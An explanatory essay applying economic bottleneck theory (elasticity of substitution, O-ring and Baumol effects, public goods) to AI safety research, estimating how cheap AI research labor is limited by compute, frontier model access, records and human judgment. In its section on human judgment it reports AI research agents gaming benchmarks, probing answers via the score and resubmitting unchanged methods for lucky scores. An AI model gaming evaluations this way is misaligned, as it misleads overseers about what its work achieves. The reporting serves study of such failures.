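# Scarce inputs to AI safety research: how bottlenecks and their owners limit what cheap research labor can achieve

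## What does it mean for research to be limited by its scarcest input?

AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend and keep them from causing serious harm. Its inputs are researchers' time, computing power, data, and access to the AI models under study. AI systems now do a growing part of the researchers' work, and research labor may eventually cost a small fraction of a human salary. Whether safety research would then grow in proportion depends on the other inputs and on the people and companies that own them.

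Suppose a safety team has 5,000 AI researchers, which are copies of an AI model that plan experiments, write code and interpret results. The team also has a cluster of 60 AI chips, which supplies about 10,000 chip-hours a week. A typical experiment, such as training a model with a hidden flaw and checking whether a test finds it, takes one researcher a week and uses 1,000 chip-hours. The cluster can therefore support ten experiments a week, which need only ten researchers. The other 4,990 can read, plan and criticize each other's plans, but they cannot run an eleventh experiment. Chip time is this team's scarce input, meaning the input whose limited supply holds output down once everything else is plentiful.

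The AI researchers need chips too. Inference compute is the computing power that runs a trained model, including one that does research, and experimental compute is the power used to train and test models in experiments. The imaginary team rents inference compute cheaply from a cloud provider but is short of experimental compute. Some economic models of AI research don't include both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, treats AI research as a set of tasks done either by human researchers or by chips running copies of a frontier model. The paper acknowledges that this approach cannot show when a shortage of experimental compute would hold progress back.

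### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements when each makes the other more useful and neither replaces the other well, like a truck and its driver. They are substitutes when a producer can easily swap one for the other, like rail and road freight. Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a cost-conscious producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. At σ = 0, the producer uses the inputs in fixed proportions whatever they cost, as the imaginary team does. Inputs count here as complements when σ is below 1 and as substitutes when it is above 1.

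The value 1 is the dividing line because of what happens to spending. Suppose that research labor becomes a hundred times cheaper while the price of compute stays put, and that σ is the same at every price:

| σ | Labor used per chip-hour | Spending on labor relative to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | falls to 1/100 |
| 0.5 | rises 10-fold | falls to 1/10 |
| 1 | rises 100-fold | unchanged |
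| 2 | rises 10,000-fold | rises 100-fold |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1, a growing share of the budget goes to the input that did not get cheaper, and output has a ceiling. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a growth model in which σ between tasks is below 1, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. When σ is above 1, there is no such ceiling, and enough cheap labor can make up for a small cluster. In practice, researchers with time to spare can compensate for limited compute by designing a smaller experiment, reusing old data, or working out on paper what they would otherwise have tested.

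### Quality, quantity and cost

Writers on AI and growth often use "bottleneck" and "weak link" for three separate ideas, which have different remedies.

The O-ring model is about quality. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. He described production as a series of *n* tasks and gave each worker a quality *q*, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task. A *q* of 0.95 can mean a 95 percent chance of perfect work and a 5 percent chance of ruining the product. Expected output is proportional to the qualities multiplied together:

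q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

With ten tasks, each done at a quality of 0.99, the product keeps 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, of its value. If one task drops to 0.5 while the other nine stay at 0.99, it keeps about 46 percent. Average quality falls by 5 percent, from 0.99 to 0.94, but output roughly halves. Perfecting the nine good tasks would lift output from 46 to 50 percent, while raising the bad one from 0.5 to 0.6 would lift it to 55 percent.

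Kremer ruled out substituting quantity for quality within one chain of tasks, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good chef. But he let firms repeat the whole chain as often as they like. A team with thousands of AI researchers could therefore run a flawed chain a thousand times and keep the runs that came out right, provided that it can recognize them. Recognizing them may be the hard part. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), two participants said the difficulty of generating research ideas lies in validation, that is, telling good ideas from bad. Repetition also uses up the chain's other inputs. Kremer observed that skilled workers are less likely to make mistakes that waste the rental value of capital. Similarly, a careless AI researcher that costs nothing per hour is still expensive if each mistake wastes 1,000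 chip-hours.

With fixed proportions, as in the case of the team with 60 chips, the quantity of each input limits output, even if every worker is flawless. Output equals the number of experiments the researchers can handle or the number the chips can support, whichever is smaller, and raising the larger number adds nothing. Economists call this a Leontief structure.

The Baumol effect is the rise in the cost of activities whose productivity grows slowly, as wages rise across the economy. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into activities in which output per hour rises steadily, such as manufacturing, and activities in which it can rise only sporadically, such as teaching and live music. His example was a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labor. The more famous string quartet example comes from his book with William Bowen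 on the performing arts, quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, where 45 minutes of Schubert takes four players three hours of labor. The players' pay has to rise even though their productivity hasn't, because otherwise, as Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* explains, the cellist leaves for a better-paying job. If wages and factory productivity both grow by 2 percent a year, the cost of making factory goods stays the same, while the cost of a concert grows by 2 percent a year and doubles in about 35 years.

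Baumol showed that if buyers keep dividing their spending between the two activities as before, the slow activity shrinks relative to the fast one, perhaps to nothing. If they insist on keeping the two outputs in the same ratio, labor has to keep moving into the slow activity, and with a constant labor force the economy's growth rate falls toward zero. So the relative cost of the slow activity always rises, but its share of spending rises only if buyers won't let its output fall relative to that of the fast one.

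Growth economists have since applied this reasoning to research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several of their models, in which the research steps that are hard to improve limit what AI can add to the production of ideas. Baumol's argument about quartets doesn't carry over directly to chips, because the costs he described rise through wages. The nearest equivalent is that a chip's owner can rent it to a commercial customer, so a safety team has to match what other users would pay.

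Each idea describes a different problem the imaginary team could have. If its AI researchers make subtle errors that spoil the results, it has an O-ring problem, and more chips will not help. If their work is sound but the cluster is full, it has a quantity problem, and better researchers will help only to the extent that they get more out of each chip-hour. If it can buy all the chip time it wants but chips now take up 95 percent of its budget, it is experiencing the Baumol effect, and may still be doing far more research than before.

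The literature blurs these distinctions. Jones and Tonetti credit their "weak links" to Kremer, though their model concerns shortages in the quantity of a task. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study steps with a Leontief structure and list "O-Ring Production" among their keywords. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, stay closer to Kremer's model. In theirs, the qualities of tasks multiply, and a worker whose machine takes over one task spends the freed time doing the remaining ones better. Partial automation can therefore raise the worker's income, because it raises the value of the tasks that still limit output.

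"Weakest link" has another meaning in the study of public goods. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer analyzed goods whose total supply equals the smallest individual contribution. One example is a sea wall that each landowner builds along his own stretch of coast, where the lowest stretch determines how well everyone is protected. The weakest link here is the person who contributes least, not the scarcest input that one producer combines with others. Hirshleifer concluded that people shirk less when everyone's protection depends on their own stretch, so the good is less undersupplied than public goods usually are. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed in experiments that free riding is lowest in this case and highest when only the largest contribution counts. Confusing the two meanings would be a serious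 mistake, because a shortage of an input such as chips gives no reason to expect people to shirk less.

### Owners, rents and public goods

Whether someone can sell a good depends on whether it is rival and whether it is excludable. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) gives the standard definitions. A good is rival if one user's use of it prevents another's. It is excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it, which depends on law as well as technology. For example, computer code becomes excludable through copyright or encryption. A public good is neither rival nor excludable.

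A chip-hour is both rival and excludable, because only one user can have it at a time and its owner can deny access. Frontier weights, the learned parameters of the most capable AI models, are excludable but not rival, since the developer can keep the file private but a second copy takes nothing from the first. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, call such goods club goods and give satellite networks and academic journals as examples. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) also classifies large language models as club goods, on the ground that they can serve millions of users at almost no extra cost. That is true of the weights but less true of the service, since every answer uses chip time that another user could have had.

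Romer contrasted a design with a skill, such as a person's ability to add. The skill is rival because the person cannot be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. An AI researcher's ability is more like a design, because it is stored in a file that anyone who holds it can copy at trivial cost. The chip that runs each copy is still rival, so cheap research labor moves scarcity away from trained people and toward things that companies own.

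A gatekeeper is an owner who decides who may use a scarce input and on what terms. Gatekeepers may collect economic rent, which is payment beyond what is needed to keep the input supplied. If a chip-hour costs its owner two dollars, including a normal return, and users pay five, the other three dollars are rent. A high price alone does not prove rent, because the costs of supply may also be high.

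Unlike a chip-hour, a published safety result, such as a method for detecting deception in language models, can be used by one developer without leaving less for the next, and the researcher cannot charge either of them. Romer named basic scientific research as an example of a public good. Safety results come close to fitting that description, but a company can keep a result to itself, and a method may be of little use to people without access to the models it works on. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety advances also make AI systems more capable, which gives those who hold them a reason to restrict them.

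Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company pays for its safety measures but cannot capture most of the benefit, while others can wait and use what it finds. Economists call this common problem with public goods underprovision, meaning that supply stays below the level at which the benefit to society of one more unit equals its cost.

### The argument in four steps

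1. AI systems make research labor cheap, at a small fraction of the cost of human researchers.
2. Some other input, such as experimental compute or access to frontier models, then limits how much safety research gets done.
3. That input has an owner who can exclude users and charge for access, so part of the money saved on labor may go to the owner.
4. Safety research stays underprovided, because its results benefit many people who do not pay for it and researchers still have to pay for the scarce input.

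The theory behind these steps is established economics, but economists did not establish it by studying AI safety research. Applying it there is an inference that can fail at any step, whether or not the other steps hold.

Research labor may stay expensive if AI systems turn out to need constant human checking. Or it may become cheap without any other input becoming a bottleneck, because researchers find ways to use less compute. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI companies' growth forecasts to disagreement over such bottlenecks, with economists treating weak links as serious constraints.

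A binding input may also have no owner who can charge for it. Participants in five of the interviews with AI researchers named data as a limiting factor. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points to human judgment, since computers invert matrices quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Good judgment commands a salary, but no single company can restrict access to it as it can to a file of weights. Where an owner does exist, competition may hold the price down to cost, or the owner may give safety researchers free access.

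Underprovision depends least on the rest. Governments, charities or the developers themselves might pay for enough safety research even at high prices, and rents would then make it more expensive but not scarce. Safety research could also remain underprovided without any rents, because the free-rider problem predates cheap AI labor and isn't caused by chip prices.

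## How much more research does near-free labor produce?

When research labor gets cheaper, the growth in output depends mainly on two numbers. One is the share of the budget that went to compute before the price of labor fell. The other is σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Economists link them with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any quantities of the inputs. The usual choice is the function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

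Y = A × [a × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is the research a laboratory completes in a year, L is its research labor, and C is its compute in chip-hours. A is overall productivity, so doubling A doubles Y if L and C stay the same. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor counts relative to compute. Doubling both L and C is assumed to double Y, which overstates output if a larger staff duplicates more of its own work.

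At σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and with A = 1 and equal weights the formula simplifies to Y = 2LC/(L+C). Ten units of labor and ten units of compute produce ten units of research. With the same compute, a thousand units of labor produce 19.8, and output stays below 20 no matter how much labor is added.

### The ceiling for a fixed budget

A laboratory with a fixed budget can do better than that, because it can spend the money it saves on labor on more chips. Suppose that it always picks the cheapest mix of inputs and is too small to affect the price of a chip-hour. If w is the price of a unit of labor and r the price of a chip-hour, the lowest possible cost of one unit of research is:

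(1/A) × [a^σ × w^(1−σ) + (1−a)^σ × r^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

The labor term and the compute term inside the brackets stand in the same ratio as spending on labor and spending on compute. If s is compute's initial share of spending, the two terms are therefore in the ratio 1−s to s. Now let labor become k times cheaper. The labor term shrinks by a factor of k^(1−σ), while the compute term stays as it was. Since a fixed budget buys more research in proportion as research gets cheaper, output rises by the factor:

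[s + (1−s)/k^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ))

As labor approaches a price of zero, the labor term disappears if σ is below 1. Output then cannot rise by more than this factor:

s^(−1/(1−σ))

Suppose a laboratory spends 10 million dollars a year, half on labor and half on compute. The table shows its output as a multiple of the original level for three values of σ, and compute's share of its spending for the middle value.

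| Price of labor | Output at σ = 0 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Compute's share of spending at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| One tenth | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 76% |
| One hundredth | 1.98 | 3.3 | 10 | 91% |
| One ten-thousandth | 2.0 | 3.9 | 100 | 99% |
| Zero | 2 | 4 | no ceiling | 100% |

At σ = 0.5, the first tenfold fall in the price of labor adds 1.3 times the original output, and the next tenfold fall adds 1.0. All further falls, down to a price of zero, add 0.7 in total. At σ = 1, this laboratory's output keeps growing in proportion to the square root of k, and compute's share of spending stays at half.

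The fourfold ceiling combines two doublings. The laboratory stops paying for labor, so it can afford twice as many chip-hours, and unlimited labor makes each chip-hour twice as productive. At σ = 0, extra labor doesn't make chip-hours more productive, so output only doubles. If the laboratory couldn't get more chips at any price, free labor would double its output at σ = 0.5 and add nothing at σ = 0.

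The ceiling depends heavily on the share of its budget that the laboratory initially spends on compute. With σ still at 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times the original output if that share is a tenth, but 1.23 times if it is nine tenths. The laboratory that starts with the smaller share approaches its ceiling slowly, and produces about 28 times its original output when labor is a hundred times cheaper.

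The ceiling also depends heavily on σ, so estimating it well requires measuring σ accurately. At σ = 0.9, the laboratory with an even split has a ceiling of 1,024 times its original output. But making labor a hundred times cheaper raises its output less than eightfold, so at that price the ceiling hardly matters. AI labor cannot become entirely free, because running AI researchers takes inference compute.

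### Benjamin Jones's model of AI in research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) is the most direct application of this reasoning to research. It models research as a large set of tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some, and a laboratory gives a task to a machine only where the machine is cheaper. How much AI speeds up progress in a field then depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are. Jones represents the strength of the bottlenecks by θ, where σ = 1/(1−θ). Most of his examples use θ = −1, or σ = 0.5, which is close to the median estimate he cites for scientific and technical fields.

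He proves that a small improvement in machine intelligence raises the rate of progress in proportion to the machines' share of research spending. Suppose a laboratory spends $3 million of its $9 million budget on machines, and the machines become 1 percent more productive. The same machine work now costs $30,000 less, a third of 1 percent of the whole budget. If the laboratory spreads that money over all its tasks, it gets a third of 1 percent more progress. Moving money between tasks would add almost nothing, because the laboratory had already divided its budget so that the last dollar spent on each task brought the same progress.

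A 1 percent improvement in machines never brings more than 1 percent more progress, since a share of spending cannot exceed 100 percent. The gain shrinks as the machines improve, because their share of spending falls. The same happens to the gain from cheaper labor in the 10-million-dollar laboratory. A 1 percent cut in the price of labor adds about 0.5 percent to output at the start, 0.24 percent once labor is ten times cheaper, and 0.09 percent once it is a hundred times cheaper.

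To estimate the effect of large improvements in AI, Benjamin Jones starts from official statistics in which labor makes up about two thirds of research spending. If the remaining third is all treated as machines that become infinitely productive, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.25. But much of that third pays for buildings, materials and equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges, which better AI does not improve. If AI performs only half of the non-labor tasks, the factor drops to 1.44.

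These numbers do not carry over directly to a safety laboratory, because his model has plentiful machine work and scarce human labor, while the laboratory example has plentiful research labor, from people or machines, and scarce compute. The mathematics is the same once s stands for the share of the input that does not improve, and his formula reproduces the 2.3, 3.3 and 4 in the table. But a safety laboratory would have to put in its own compute share, which cannot be inferred from the two thirds he uses for human labor. The case with the factor of 1.44 is the nearest to the laboratory's, because experimental equipment holds progress back there as well as people.

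For this reason, he expects the gain to differ widely between fields. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all tasks are cognitive, a superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work, the gain may be modest. Safety research includes both kinds of work, since proving something about a training method takes little compute but testing the method on a large model may take a lot.

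His multiples also describe the initial jump in the speed of progress. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, the gain shrinks over time. He cites evidence that this has happened in the economy as a whole and in the improvement of computer chips.

### What past automation suggests

Machines have been getting cheaper and better for a long time, so economic history offers some evidence on what happens when one input improves much faster than another. Jones and Tonetti used that history to estimate how much automation contributed to economic growth in the United States, though they still call their numbers preliminary.

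They broke down total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that increases in labor and capital do not explain. It averaged 1.2 percent a year in private business between 1950 and 2023. To find out which tasks machines had taken over, they had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list each sector's essential tasks and judge decade by decade whether machines did them. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They also assumed that firms tend to automate tasks that use more labor than average.

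On these assumptions, machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if machines had kept improving at that pace but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth would not have happened. Capital's share of income in 2023 would have been close to zero instead of 42 percent, for the same reason that labor's share of spending shrinks in the laboratory example. Most of the benefit of better machines has therefore come from using them for more tasks.

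The 87 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that σ = 0.3 between tasks. At σ = 0.1 the loss is 57 percent, and at σ = 0.5 it is 134 percent, which would mean that productivity had fallen. The AI tool's judgments matter even more. If automation actually happened at half the pace the tool estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

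Computers are an example that does not depend on those judgments. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computers are everywhere. Yet computing equipment's share of private business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Jones and Tonetti point out that the share fell because the price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect when σ is below 1.

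They also asked what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks today. If those tasks now account for a third of the economy, their rough figure for cognitive work, output rises by 18 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 50 percent at σ = 0.5. Benjamin Jones, using the same third and a σ of 0.5, finds that output rises by a factor of 2.25, compared with their 1.5. His figure is higher because his laboratory can spend what it saves on more of the scarce input, whereas the supply of inputs to an entire economy is fixed. Similarly, one safety laboratory may be able to buy more chip time without affecting the price, but all AI research together may not.

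For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti simulated an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas speed up further automation. They ran it with two assumptions about machines:

| Assumption | Growth in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Machines keep improving as they have in private business | 2.0 percent a year at the start, 2.5 percent by 2075 |
| All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry | 4.2 percent a year at the start, almost 10 percent by 2040 |

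In the slower simulation, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would be at constant growth. In the faster one, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The results differ between versions of the work. In Charles Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the faster scenario reaches 13 percent.

None of this measures safety research, and human labor is again the scarce input, but the slowness carries over. Even when machines improve at the pace of the computer industry, growth takes decades to explode because output still depends on the tasks that machines have not taken over.

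### The value of the tasks that remain

The shortages discussed so far involve too little of some input. When the problem is quality instead, as in Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model, automation can still raise output a great deal, and it also changes the value of the remaining work.

Suppose, for example, that a project has five tasks, each done at a quality of 0.8, so that it keeps about 33 percent of its full value. Raising one task from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 4 percentage points. If machines do the other four tasks perfectly, the project keeps 80 percent of its value, and the same improvement in the last task adds 10 points, almost two and a half times as much.

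For this reason, Gans and Goldfarb argue that common measures of a job's exposure to AI overstate how many workers AI will displace. Those measures add up the tasks AI can do as if each were separate. In their model, automating one task changes the return to automating the others. A firm may therefore have to automate several tasks together to gain anything, even if the machines improve smoothly.

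Demirer and colleagues reach a related conclusion for steps that depend on each other in fixed proportions. AI can carry out adjacent steps as one chain, so the gain depends both on how many steps it can do and on whether they are adjacent. It can make sense to let AI do a step that people do better if that step is in the middle of a chain. Better AI may bring little benefit at first and much more later. Cheap research labor could therefore raise the output of safety research in jumps, for instance when AI systems can both run an experiment and check the result without a person stepping in between.

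Gans and Goldfarb write about workers, so applying their result to chips is an inference, but the production function supports it. With equal weights, σ = 0.5 and a fixed amount of compute, increasing labor from an amount equal to compute to an unlimited amount quadruples the research that one extra chip-hour adds. So a chip can become far more valuable without its owner improving it. In his slides, Charles Jones makes the general point that weak links are the source of scarcity and therefore earn high returns.

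### Can AI remove the bottlenecks too?

All of these ceilings assume that the bottlenecks persist. The main objection is that AI will remove them one after another, so a ceiling calculated today is a poor guide to output in ten years. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor, and that what matters then is how fast machines take over tasks. The post predicts that robots will do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

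The economists' models do not rule this out. Jones and Tonetti distinguish three long-run cases. If people must always do 5 percent of tasks, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent raises output about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve. If machines take over every task within a finite time, growth explodes. In the third case, some tasks always need people but their share shrinks toward zero, and growth can explode or stay finite. In the slower simulation the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so it might be impossible to tell from decades of data which one the economy is on.

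Benjamin Jones also finds that the share of research tasks that AI automates matters more than how intelligent the AI is. In his main example, an infinitely productive AI that automates a quarter of the remaining human research tasks speeds up progress at most fourfold, and one that automates 90 percent speeds it up by as much as 225 times. AI cannot speed up progress tenfold until it automates about half of those tasks, however intelligent it is. If it automates 60 percent, machines have to become 100 times more productive to reach a tenfold speedup, but if it automates 80 percent, they only have to become 10 times more productive.

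Other models give more optimistic results for the timing or the outcome. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as data accumulates, and automation can spread to all tasks in the long run even when tasks are complements. This spread outweighs the Baumol effect, so machines' share of income rises. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* itself sets σ at 1 in its model of research tasks, so that model has no ceiling. Charles Jones accepts that removing weak links would accelerate growth, but argues that the large gains are delayed because the vast majority of weak links must be removed first.

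The disagreement is therefore mostly about speed and human labor, so the objection is weaker against a shortage of compute than against the models it targets. In a scenario with near-free research labor, AI has already replaced most of the people in the laboratory, and compute then limits output. Bayesian Investor also expects weak links to limit growth after 2030, mostly ones that do not involve human labor, such as energy.

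To raise the ceiling on safety research, AI labor would have to make chips cheaper or get more out of each chip-hour. If researchers find a way to get the same results from half the chip-hours, the laboratory's ceiling rises from 4 to 8, and if they need only a tenth, it rises to 40. Everyone else who can use such a discovery, including the companies that build the systems under study, would also get more from their chips.

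## Which inputs to AI safety research stay scarce when labor is cheap?

The laboratory in the ceiling calculations had only two inputs, labor and compute. A real safety project also needs models to study, records of how those models were made and used, people who can tell whether a result is true, and a way to divide work among many researchers. Any of these could limit output once AI systems supply the labor.

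| Input | Safety work that needs it | Rival? | Can an owner withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | Running AI researchers and the models they question | Yes | Yes |
| Experimental compute | Training and testing models in experiments | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier weights and internals | Studying how the most capable models work, and retraining them | No | Yes |
| Records of training and deployment | Explaining why a model misbehaves and finding out how often it does | No | Yes |
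| Human judgment | Choosing what to measure and which results to trust | Yes | Experts control only their own time |
| Ability to coordinate | Dividing work among AI researchers and combining the results | No, because others can copy a method | Single tools, but not the ability in general |

### Inference compute and the price of AI labor

Two studies from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, indicate roughly what AI labor costs. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents try to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This problem stands in for a future one, in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

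Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours combined. The project cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Anthropic says this total covers tokens and model training, so it includes both labor and experiments.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report that labor alone cost about $4 an hour for agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and $150 an hour for human safety researchers. The agents worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train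 a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip, and send the result to a separate evaluator. The evaluator measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed.

According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Human researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents surpassed the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, though. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

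Five agents working for the full 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost only $960, but the developer decides what its models may be used for and can withhold the best AI labor. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. A safety team can fall back on an open-weight model if it has the chips to run one and the model is good enough.

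### Experimental compute

Chen and colleagues' main experiments needed little experimental compute. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours, or about a third of a chip-hour per hour of agent work. But they also ran week-long experiments on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, giving each of twelve agents its own eight chips.

If a chip-hour costs $2 and an agent costs $4 an hour, training makes up about 14 percent of the combined cost of training and labor for the small models and 80 percent for the large ones, without counting the chips that test the results. If σ is 0.5 and labor became free, a laboratory could produce at most about 55 times as much research with the small-model budget and at most 1.6 times as much with the large-model budget. AI labor is already such a small share of the cost of the large experiments that making it cheaper would change little.

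Chen and colleagues expect studying harder failures to take more compute. Some may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that safety may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### Model internals and developers' records

How much access to a model a study needs depends on its question. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. They recorded whether each paper used models from the researchers' own organization, open-source models, or models behind an API, which lets a program send prompts and receive answers.

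| Research area | What it often needs | Own models | API | Open-source | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment: making models behave as users want | Training the model further | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation: measuring abilities and safety | Sending prompts and reading answers | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability: explaining how models work inside | Reading and changing the model's internal values | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
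| Robustness: withstanding attacks and unfamiliar inputs | Training the model further and seeing the probabilities behind its answers | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

No alignment or interpretability paper relied on an API alone. Company researchers used their own organization's models in 26 of 37 papers, while academic researchers did so in one of 18. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access often determines which projects they pursue. The counts date from early 2023, but the main reason for the pattern still applies, since studying how a model arrives at an answer requires access to its internals.

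Some questions require records of how a model was trained as well as the model itself. One interviewee studied how training changes behaviors it does not directly target. Without the training data, the researcher could not tell whether a model had copied a worrying behavior from the data or developed it by generalizing. Bucknall and Trager also describe an author who explained a model's behavior by its training on human feedback. After publication, several credible sources told the author that the model had received no such training, so the explanation no longer applied.

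Other useful records include copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The developer can share all of these without losing them, but outsiders cannot recreate them by hiring more AI researchers.

Deployment records, such as logs of users' requests and the model's responses, are useful for a similar reason. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are only proxies for misbehavior in actual use. Logs would allow a more direct check, but a developer may refuse to share them at any price because they can contain private conversations.

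### Does safety research need frontier models?

If small open-weight models were good enough for safety research, frontier model developers would control little of what that research needs. Researchers disagree about how far such models are good enough.

In seven of Bucknall and Trager's interviews, researchers brought up abilities that appear only in larger models. One was remembering that x and y stand for certain words and using them correctly in a conversation. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do this easily, but the large open models of the time struggled. A researcher studying how models perform a task learns little from one that cannot do it. AI companies have used similar arguments to justify building larger models.

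Much safety research has never involved a frontier model. In 2023, most interpretability research used toy models, some with a single layer, because the techniques took too much computation to run on the largest models. Access to frontier weights would have helped these researchers little until their methods improved.

More recent experiments support both sides. Chen and colleagues' agents developed their methods on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied the method badly and that it could still work.

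They also found that some approaches, including reinforcement learning, mostly failed on small models but might succeed on more capable ones. A team without frontier access could therefore adopt a method that does not work on frontier models, or discard one that would.

Outsiders could not have run Chen and colleagues' last experiment without Anthropic's help, because it required an unreleased model and permission to train it. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, before it had received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The measure covered only the ten failures in the study.

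Small models therefore seem adequate for developing methods against failures that small models already show. Before anyone relies on such a method in a frontier model, someone has to test it there. For failures that only frontier models show, researchers need frontier access from the start. Open-weight models keep improving, so outsiders can study more of these failures, but new frontier models may show new failures.

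### Human judgment about results

In both Anthropic studies, a computer could score the results, and the agents needed little human direction. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well. But the value of the work depended on which tests people had chosen.

For example, one team of agents tried to protect a model against prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in material that the model reads. The team saw its score on only one benchmark, where it closed 71 percent of the gap. On two related benchmarks that the team had not seen, its method closed the gap by 2 percent on one and widened it by 12 percent on the other.

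A good benchmark can also mislead if agents find a way to cheat on it. In the earlier study, agents worked out the correct answers to some test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' tricks. In the later study, monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

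Even an honest result needs careful interpretation. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents' fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. But according to the full paper, scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The methods passed anyway because the check could rule out a collapse in capability but could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

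Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues studied what happens when no automatic score exists. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running AI models, and credits for chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

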